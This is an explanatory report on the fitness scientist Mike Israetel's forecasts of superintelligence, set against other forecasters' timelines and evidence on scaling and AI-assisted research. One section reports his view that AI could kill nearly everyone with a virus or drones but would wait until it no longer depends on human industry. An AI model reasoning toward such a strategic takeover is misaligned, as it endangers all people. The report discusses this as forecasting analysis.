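# Mike Israetel's predictions of when AGI and superintelligence will arrive

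## Who Mike Israetel is and which dates he has given

Mike Israetel is an exercise scientist and fitness entrepreneur who also makes public predictions about artificial intelligence. He worked at a private training studio in Manhattan, decided he did not know enough, and enrolled at East Tennessee State University for a doctorate in sport physiology under Mike Stone, according to the show notes on Peter Attia MD, a physician's podcast site. He later taught at Temple University, Lehman College and the University of Central Missouri. He also co-founded Renaissance Periodization, a training and nutrition company that trades as RP Strength, and competes in bodybuilding and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Millions of people follow his fitness advice online, and he discusses AI and the future on a second YouTube channel, Making Progress. He has no professional background in AI and, according to the notes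 to Machine Learning Street Talk's *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix* (2025), a long interview on a podcast for AI specialists, calls himself a "dilettante" in the field.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though forecasters draw the line in different places. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that far exceeds people in almost every cognitive field. Some writers set the bar lower. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a critical essay on AI doomsayers, describes ASI as "smarter-than-human machines", and Israetel's own definition is fairly loose. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels. Someone's timeline for AGI may be years shorter than their timeline for ASI, so it matters which of the two a date refers to. Israetel's dates are nearly all for ASI.

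### 2025: one year, from memory

The earliest forecast attributed to him is also the least certain, because it is known here only by his own later account. In May 2026 he recalled making "some wacky predictions" the year before on the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, including that superintelligence was "likely to be as early as 2026". He thought that prediction was "looking pretty damn good". His remarks appear in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026), a transcript published by Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the danger that AI will kill everyone.

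The Lonsdale episode, from early 2025, includes nearly eight minutes on AI. A chapter starting at 16:41 covers why the subject obsesses Israetel, and another starting at 21:00 covers misuse, threats and capabilities. But Lonsdale's notes, in *Dr. Mike Israetel on Miracle Drugs, the Aesthetic Revolution, Living to 200*, give no year for superintelligence. Their only dated forecast is that Israetel expected an "aesthetic revolution" to begin changing the world in the 2030s. The episode discusses this revolution alongside modern drugs and anti-ageing technology.

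Israetel's 2025 prediction of superintelligence in 2026 rests on what he remembered a year later, when he believed events were proving him right. That doesn't suggest he made it up, but it is a reason to be careful with the exact wording, because "likely to be as early as 2026" has two possible meanings. He may have meant that 2026 was the probable year. He may equally have meant that it was the earliest year worth taking seriously, in which case an arrival in 2029 would still have fit his prediction.

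His other appearances that year do little to settle the matter. On 26 March 2025 he was a guest of Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing. According to Summify's *The Future of Fitness*, a machine-made summary of their conversation, the two men agreed that AI and biotechnology have brought humanity to the edge of monumental change. The summary gives no year. Coconote's unsigned notes, *Insights from Dr. Mike Israel's Interview* (2025), seem to cover the same conversation and give a timeframe of ten to fifteen years, or up to about 2040, for rapid advances in both fields. The notes get his surname wrong, and the timeframe is for progress in general, so it should not be read as a rival date for superintelligence.

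Israetel first debated Liron Shapira on 8 May 2025. Doom Debates' *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) runs for two and a quarter hours, but its chapter list shows under four minutes on AGI timelines, starting at 30:58. By 34:49 the conversation had moved on to what superhuman AI could do. The episode notes include no predicted year for AGI. A year later, Shapira recalled that they had disagreed about whether a superintelligence would consume the Earth or prefer to study the people on it.

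Timelines came up earlier and for longer in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview of 24 December 2025, where Israetel appeared with the bodybuilder and exercise physiologist Jared Feather. "When is superintelligence coming?" is the first question listed in the show's notes, and a chapter called "ASI Timelines & Definitions" starts at 4:15 and lasts about six minutes. These notes also give no year. The only record of which year he was predicting for superintelligence during 2025 is therefore what he said himself in 2026.

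### The February 2026 post

The February 2026 post on X is much more reliable evidence because its wording dates from the time of the forecast. The post opens with "It begins" and says ASI will "likely" arrive in 2026 and "almost certainly" in 2027. Three months later, Shapira read it aloud to Israetel, who acknowledged it as his and elaborated on it.

Those two phrases most naturally mean that superintelligence will probably arrive by the end of 2026 and, if not, almost certainly by the end of 2027. He gave no percentages, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide what probability "likely" stands for.

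In the same post, he defined ASI by its ability to do computer work very quickly and at least as well as people. He called this "narrow ASI", and it is a lower bar than the usual definition. He also predicted that an AI-powered "cornucopia" of scientific discoveries would noticeably begin towards the end of 2026 and keep growing after that. A system might meet his definition in 2026 but take another year or two to produce discoveries that anybody outside a laboratory noticed.

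### The May 2026 debate and the years after 2027

Israetel gave his latest known forecast when he returned to Doom Debates on 12 May 2026, and he suggested that part of his prediction had already come true. "In some ways we already have it," he said of superintelligence. He argued that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, would have counted as superintelligent by the standards of 2021. As evidence, he said that mathematicians were receiving proofs from the model that took them days or weeks to check.

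He then made predictions that reached much further into the future than those in the post. The table lists the milestones he gave Shapira and the phrases he used to show how sure he was.

| When | What he expects | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | The amount of innovation coming from AI starts to "foom", slang for a very fast rise | Stated flatly |
| 2027 | AI discovers drugs that extend life and changes how people understand microprocessors | Stated flatly |
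| 2028 | AI "in the cloud", meaning in data centres, is superintelligent "by almost every measure" | "absolutely" |
| By 2030 | Working robots in factories and homes | "I do believe that" |
| Early to mid 2030s | AI is able to kill nearly everyone | "probably", "if I was vibing" |
| 2031 to 2036, or about 2041 | AI can do without human industry | Five to ten years if "psychotically optimistic", "maybe more like fifteen" |
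| By 2040 | Many people live "in the cloud" as digital minds | "I think" |

Israetel is less confident about later dates. He states his claims about 2027 and 2028 without hedging, but says the one about the early 2030s is a hunch.

The entries on danger and independence overlap in time but describe different abilities. Israetel thinks AI could kill nearly everyone, with an engineered virus or tiny drones, well before it could run mines and chip factories by itself. An AI that attacked in that interval would destroy the industry that keeps it running, so he expects it to hold off. The five-to-fifteen-year figure is his estimate of when AI will stop needing people, and he thinks superintelligence will have arrived long before then. He told Shapira that AI would have "godlike intelligence" substantially before it had godlike control of the physical world.

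In his February post, Israetel described AI that excels at many important kinds of computer work as "almost certainly" due in 2027. His 2028 date is for AI that is superintelligent by nearly any standard, so it isn't necessarily a delay. The year he has named for ASI in its usual sense is therefore probably 2028, not 2026 or 2027.

Even that slightly oversimplifies his position, because he was not consistent over the two hours. Early in the conversation he spoke of AI becoming "substantially smarter than humans" within "the next several years", and vastly smarter several years after that. Later, while arguing that good AI systems would defend people against bad ones, he asked Shapira to suppose, for the sake of argument, that "real smart ASI" existed in all the major labs "in like 2030". He may have picked a late year to be safe. Still, a listener could come away with anything from "already,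 in some ways" to 2030, because Israetel talked quickly and used one word for several levels of ability.

None of these sources contains a separate year for AGI. The closest is an exchange in which Shapira remarked that they both put "godlike AGI" maybe fourteen years away, and Israetel said yes. Much earlier in the debate, the two had agreed that by 2040 AI would look to people roughly as today's society would look to someone from biblical times. That is superintelligence in the strongest sense, even though Shapira called it AGI, so Israetel's answer should not be read as a prediction of AGI in 2040. His dates for ASI imply either that AGI comes sooner or that he sees little point in marking it as a separate stage.

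### What moved between 2025 and 2026

If his memory of the Lonsdale interview is right, Israetel gave 2026 as his headline year in early 2025 and again in February 2026, and was still pleased with it that May. Unlike most forecasts of this kind, his did not move later as the year approached.

He may have become more committed to his dates. "As early as 2026" can be read as allowing for a later date, but in the February post he described 2027 as all but certain. His predictions of the 2028 milestone and the 2030 robots first appear in May 2026, so there are no earlier versions to compare them with.

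In early 2025, Israetel told Lonsdale that the aesthetic revolution would start in the 2030s. A year later, he expected AI to be discovering longevity drugs by 2027. The two dates are compatible, since a drug discovered in 2027 would still take years to reach the public.

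## What he means by superintelligence and how his dates compare with others'

Israetel's dates are early by almost any standard, partly because he counts more systems as superintelligent than most forecasters do. The definition in his February post, as Shapira read it out, has four parts:

1. The AI can do "many important types of currently human computer work".
2. It does that work orders of magnitude faster than people.
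3. The quality of its thinking is "comparable or above" the human level, in fields like science, mathematics, engineering and biology.
4. Invention, and deep change in industry and daily life, then speed up to rates "radically beyond our current base".

This "narrow ASI", he wrote, was about to set off a broad industrial revolution.

### How high the bar is

The words "many" and "comparable" make Israetel's definition much easier to meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "superintelligence" for a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his definition in a collection of attempts to define AGI and related ideas. Israetel requires only that an AI perform about as well as people in many fields and work much faster. An AI that produced engineering designs no better than a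 competent engineer's, but finished an hour's work in four seconds, would meet Israetel's requirements for quality and speed. It probably wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition, though one could argue that working nine hundred times faster is itself a way of greatly exceeding human performance.

*Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues (2023), offers a finer scale that grades AI systems on performance and breadth. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, the performance grades start at "no AI", followed by "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For breadth, a system is either narrow, handling a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general,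 handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the resulting grid. The grid lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as "superhuman narrow AI". It labels systems that are both superhuman and general "artificial superintelligence" and marks that level as not yet achieved. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that general-purpose systems of about 2024 had reached only the "emerging" grade, which is far down the scale.

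On the DeepMind grid, Israetel's "narrow ASI" is closer to Stockfish's box than to the one for superintelligence, but it fits neither well. It covers many kinds of work across four large fields, which is broader than a clearly scoped set of tasks. "Comparable" quality could also mean anything from "competent" upwards, depending on whom he is comparing the AI with. His phrase better suits a middle category, which the grid lacks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "broad" column between narrow and general for a "diverse and complex set of tasks across multiple domains", which is very close to what Israetel means by "many".

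Even "comparable" is hard to check. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, says that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

The last part of Israetel's definition concerns what happens in the world once the AI exists. He told Shapira that he defines superintelligence by its impact: far more scientific discovery, deeper understanding, and new factory processes that make things people can use. By contrast, one principle behind the DeepMind levels is to judge a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Israetel's impact requirement is the hardest part of his definition to meet. An AI can write a good drug proposal in a minute, but laboratory work, regulatory review and patient trials take much longer. He also did not say how large an increase would count as "radically" beyond today's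 rate.

Israetel may not have meant the change in the pace of invention as a condition. The post introduces it with "This leads to", which reads more like a prediction of what narrow ASI will cause. His remark about impact three months later is a better reason to treat it as part of the definition. The distinction matters for scoring because an AI could meet every other condition and leave the pace of invention roughly where it was. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to score a forecast of AGI in 2027, describes a sensible rule used by the State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report scores a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest.

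### Three test cases

A chess engine plays better and far faster than any person, so it meets the speed and quality criteria in Israetel's definition of superintelligence. But the definition requires "many" activities and chess is only one, and the engine has not set off a wave of inventions. The definition is loose, but it doesn't imply that superintelligence arrived decades ago with chess engines.

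His own example is GPT-5.5 as someone in 2021 would have seen it. He asked Shapira to imagine reading its output that year. The reader would know that no human was faking it, because nobody could type that fast, and after checking the logic would conclude that "this thing is a thinking machine". He said it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person and thought at a higher order of complexity than most humans. This description covers speed and quality, and the model can do enough kinds of work to make a fair case for "many" as well.

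His claim that GPT-5.5 is superintelligent "by 2021 definitions" is weaker. Bostrom's definition was already years old in 2021, and GPT-5.5 doesn't meet it. Israetel is describing how astonished people in 2021 would have been. They would also have had no evidence about rates of invention, which nobody can observe by chatting with a model.

Near the start of the same conversation, in May 2026, he had given some evidence against broad superintelligence, with examples that suggested AI was much more useful in some parts of his work than in others. He wanted an AI that could sort his email and run his schedule, but said the technology was "just not there yet". He also thought AI understood moving, three-dimensional scenes substantially less well than text, which matters for his work coaching people on how to lift weights. But his company's staff were using Anthropic's Claude so heavily that he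 described them as "10Xing the throughput".

A harder case is a model that proves new theorems but cannot manage an email inbox. It fails Bostrom's test, since dealing with other people's requests is surely a domain of interest. It could pass most of Israetel's test, because email is not among the fields he lists and "many" allows exceptions, but it would also need to do comparable work in other fields, such as engineering and biology.

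Forecasters have not settled how much weight to give messy work such as handling an inbox. In a July 2026 episode, the podcaster Rob Wiblin listed the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A proof is clean work because it is either right or wrong, while an inbox is messy because many of the relevant facts are only in somebody's head. Wiblin (2026) described experiments that researchers use to measure the gap, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Israetel can leave messy work out of his list of fields, but the requirement for a radical rise in invention still involves it, because getting a drug or a new chip into use takes a great many emails.

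### What other forecasters expect

The best-known forecast near Israetel's is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

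The scenario's title has misled people. The authors explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall later than the most likely single year because the remaining probability is spread over decades. Lifland's own median for AGI was about 2031 when the scenario came out.

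Their more recent forecasts use precisely defined milestones. One is the "Automated Coder", reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. A later, harder milestone is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts slightly. A reader commented on the post that Kokotajlo's median for the expert-level milestone was now less than two and a half years away, which would put it before about February 2029.

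Kokotajlo spoke again in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026). In his opening answer, he called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". Patel went further in the introduction, saying that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, has longer timelines, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

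Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027* but gives later dates than Kokotajlo. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it an even chance of arriving by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports even later dates from a panel.

| Who | When stated | What event | Date or probability |
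|---|---|---|---|
| Israetel | February 2026 | "Narrow ASI" | "Likely" 2026, "almost certainly" 2027 |
| Israetel | May 2026 | AI superintelligent "by almost every measure" | 2028, "absolutely" |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year; medians later |
| Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic, as cited in *AI 2027* | By April 2025 | AGI, with no shared definition | Within five years |
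| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid 2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid 2030 |
| Shapira | May 2026 | AI with godlike power | "A little bit shorter" than Israetel's timeline |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, as reported by Lee |
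| Kokotajlo, as summarised by Patel | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, as summarised by Patel | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, as summarised by Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Different events and real disagreements

Much of the gap between Israetel's 2027 and the panel's 2050 comes from different definitions, rather than different views on the speed of AI progress. The panel was forecasting AI that can affordably outperform the top 10% of experts at nearly every task that doesn't require a body, while Israetel was forecasting AI that matches people at many things, so both could be right.

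A person with a long timeline for one event can still expect a great deal from 2027. Erdil puts full automation around 2040, but he told Patel that by next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Alexander wrote that AI was already "smart" enough, in a certain sense, to do most knowledge work. He thought it was held back because it gets confused, makes things up, and is poor at acting on its own or grasping its situation. Israetel's complaint about his inbox is similar, but the two men differ over whether to call such AI superintelligence.

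Shapira made his "a little bit shorter" remark right after Israetel had estimated that AI would need five to fifteen years to manage without human industry. He added that their timelines probably differed by no more than a factor of two. Shapira expects nanotechnology by 2040, and perhaps the literal reassembly of the Earth. He was comparing timelines for when AI becomes independent and immensely powerful, so he was not endorsing a prediction of superintelligence in 2026.

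Israetel and other forecasters still disagree when they predict similar events. His 2028 milestone, superintelligence by almost every measure, is at least as demanding as AI that is more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, one of the more aggressive forecasters who publish their numbers, gives the latter slightly better than even odds of arriving before 2029, and Erdil gives it about a one in five chance. Israetel's date is the same as Kokotajlo's, but he is more confident, saying "absolutely".

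Israetel's 2027 and Alexander's 2034 aren't directly comparable, because Israetel's is a date of near-certainty and Alexander's is a date of even odds. The middle half of Alexander's probability spans eighteen years, from 2027 to 2045, while Israetel goes from "likely" to "almost certainly" in one year. The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. Israetel attached no such condition to his dates, which makes his confidence even more striking.

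Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI that does AI research would produce runaway improvement with the chips and data already available. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Erdil and Lifland disagree less about how fast AI's benchmark scores will rise than about whether higher scores bring human-level AI much closer. Israetel is clearly nearer to Lifland on this, given his interest in mathematicians' proofs.

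His requirement about invention puts him furthest from the others. Alexander has a comparable milestone, named after Bostrom, which is AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it controlled resources like labs and factories. He gives even odds that it arrives within ten years of AGI, and in the scenario he finds most likely, it comes in the late 2030s. Israetel expected the flood of discoveries to begin noticeably at the end of 2026. If "radically beyond" means roughly a hundredfold, his date is about a decade earlier than Alexander's. The gap is smaller if it means two or three times the present rate, but that reading doesn't fit the word "radically" well.

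Israetel's dates are still earlier than others' when the definitions match, but by less than his headline dates would imply. His 2026 and 2027 are not far out of line for fast, competent computer work in many fields, which others thought AI could nearly do. For superintelligence in the usual sense, he and Kokotajlo are both at the early end of the range, but Israetel is far more certain. Alexander, who is no sceptic, expects a radical change in the pace of invention years later than Israetel does.

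Predicting an earlier date than a panel of experts is weaker evidence of a mistake in this field than in most. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. A delay of that size would matter little for a median forecast of 2028, but it could easily make an "almost certainly" for 2027 wrong.

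## Why he expects superintelligence so soon

In the May 2026 debate with Shapira, Israetel gave four reasons to expect fast progress: bigger training runs, the speed at which models have improved, AI that helps to build AI, and AI's first mathematical discoveries. He has never set out one overall argument for his dates. He brought up training runs and AI that helps to build AI mainly to argue that no company would pull far ahead of its rivals, so the link between those reasons and 2026 or 2027 is partly this report's reconstruction.

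### Bigger training runs

Israetel believes more computing power reliably makes a better model, so he thinks the next big jump is only months away. His example was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. He said the next version was training on "the biggest cluster ever", and "we all know how the scaling laws work". He wouldn't bet against it being smarter than every rival when it came out.

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. The error measures how badly the model guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in text it has not seen before. Some error will always remain, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The rest, called "reducible" error, is roughly proportional to the computing power used in training raised to a negative exponent. If the exponent is −0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power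 multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by 21%. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

Lower error doesn't translate directly into ability, either, because the error is an average over all the text a model predicts, including many easy words, and a job may depend on a few hard ones. Still, the two are connected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. His view is plausible, since a model that predicts the last line of a proof well has probably followed the proof.

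The effect can be uneven. In a toy example, a task has 100 steps and any slip ruins the result. A model that slips on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time. If it slips 11% less often, it succeeds 41% of the time, and if it slips half as often, 61%. A scaling law for prediction error doesn't specify the starting slip rate.

The usual measure also leaves out the second stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan's data include models with similar pretraining error but different capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude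 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), reports a larger gap between two OpenAI models with roughly equal error. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3, a reasoning model, scored 149.

Israetel's bet on Grok has not held up especially well. Even if having the biggest cluster once gave Grok a lead, Grok had lost it by November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, with a score of 174. The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

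Computing power may explain less of recent progress than Israetel assumed. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

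Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the training compute to reach the same capability. On the −0.05 law, a sixfold gain would cut reducible error by about 9%, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in hardware. Two years of such gains would equal a 36-fold increase in computing power on the same chips. Estimates vary widely, though. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of about threefold a year for pretraining up to 2023, but estimates 16 to 60 times a year for later models, including gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

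The newest evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining error of 13 models, measured on code it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures for the AI evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a fixed scaling law, with computing power growing at a steady rate, the decline should have slowed.

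gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, which fits this account. If gw is right, part of the steep stretch is OpenAI catching up, and extending the line through 2027 would be a mistake. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability showed no matching acceleration.

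Israetel was right to expect rapid progress in 2026. He gave too much credit to large clusters, and his case would be stronger if it started from algorithms.

### The pace of improvement since 2021

Israetel's thought experiment, in which someone in 2021 sees GPT-5.5's output, is also an argument about speed. In five years, the argument goes, AI went from producing clumsy text to being something that person would have called a thinking machine, so at that pace it will surpass people in another year or two.

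The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the pace of AI progress more reliably than anyone's memory of 2021. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), explains that the method places models and tests on a single numerical scale, even when the models did not all take the same tests. This is useful because models max out most tests within a few years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, and Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it within days. A gain of 20 points in a year is well above the 14 a year that Epoch had measured since September 2024.

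AI progress is real and has recently sped up, but its pace isn't enough to date the arrival of superintelligence. At 14 to 20 points a year, the best score would be between 190 and 197 at the end of 2027, but nobody knows which score corresponds to superintelligence. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin in July 2026 that people often make the mistake of inferring timelines from such trends. He argued that AI goes from poor to near-perfect on one benchmark after another, and nobody can say whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. The tests are also getting worse at telling strong models apart. In the title of METR's autumn update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

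A fast year isn't necessarily the start of a faster trend, either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for a jump at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring forward gains that it couldn't repeat every year. Todd thought it unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

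A year of rising AI scores had made little difference to Israetel's own work. Asked about his biggest productivity gain of the previous year, he said his personal use of AI "hasn't changed much" because the things he needed were still beyond it.

### A foom in every laboratory

Shapira suggested that Israetel didn't expect a foom. "I see a foom, but I see a foom everywhere," Israetel replied. He said every laboratory now has "its own stack of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. He said Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google keep overtaking one another, and he thinks know-how leaks too easily for any of them to keep a lead. If he is right, each advance will help to produce the next, and a failure at one company will hardly slow progress.

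Four such companies make this more robust but not necessarily faster. If all four discover the same training trick, the field advances no further than if one had. They also compete for the same chips and electricity. The argument therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research inside a single company, and the 2026 evidence on that is mixed.

The best evidence for Israetel's view comes from Anthropic. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, reports METR's finding that the pace of the company's overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff informally claimed that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. O'Shei also notes that METR's public report left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports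 that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but puts AI's share below half.

His reasoning starts from a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Research needs both ideas and the computing power to test them. If computing power stays fixed, labour has to increase about 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress, and a twelvefold increase would speed it up only about fourfold. But a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have done so. In that case, some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI would have come from the extra hardware.

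The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that self-improvement is needed to explain the acceleration. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection, breaks the Epoch index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused Anthropic's doubling, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again too, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

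Google DeepMind's evidence gives Israetel's prediction less support. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, but the company attributed this to computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November.

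Those statements could both be true. AI might do a large share of the research while the pace stays the same, because each new advance is harder to find than the last. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. Either way, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the October measurement does not support a foom "everywhere".

Ord has the most developed argument that self-improvement probably won't lead to an explosion. He told Wiblin that AI research is now a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems that take over coding and simple experiments first. In the classic picture, one program rewrote its own code repeatedly until it surpassed people. But coding may not be what holds research back. Someone also has to choose which experiments are worth running, spot the important problems and invent new designs, and in July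 Ord did not think AI had shown those abilities. Even if an AI had them all, progress might level off as the problems got harder or as it reached fundamental limits.

Ord doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. He defines transformative AI as AI able to take over the world and at least double the speed of science. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. Such a wide range is hard to reconcile with Israetel's "almost certainly".

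Other well-placed people are closer to Israetel. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further reinforcement learning and other post-training. Such AIs could then most likely build even smarter ones. These views make a foom in 2027 a serious possibility, though not nearly certain.

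### From proofs to a flood of discoveries

The mathematical results of spring 2026 were Israetel's most concrete evidence. GPT-5.5 was producing proofs for old questions, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Israetel saw these proofs as the first of many AI discoveries, which he expected to reach medicine and chip design soon.

He was right about mathematics, where AI has since solved much more famous problems. His inference from mathematics to medicine is weaker. Ord pointed out that AI's recent leaps are concentrated in tasks where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever worked. To learn to run a café profitably this way, it would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Drug discovery is somewhere in between, because software can score a molecule's shape in seconds, but finding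 out whether the molecule lengthens life requires testing it in a body.

Israetel's own example also contains a bottleneck. If a model takes an hour to write a proof and a mathematician takes two weeks to check it, producing more proofs lengthens the queue of unchecked ones. Proof-checking software can shorten that queue, but nothing comparable exists for a drug trial.

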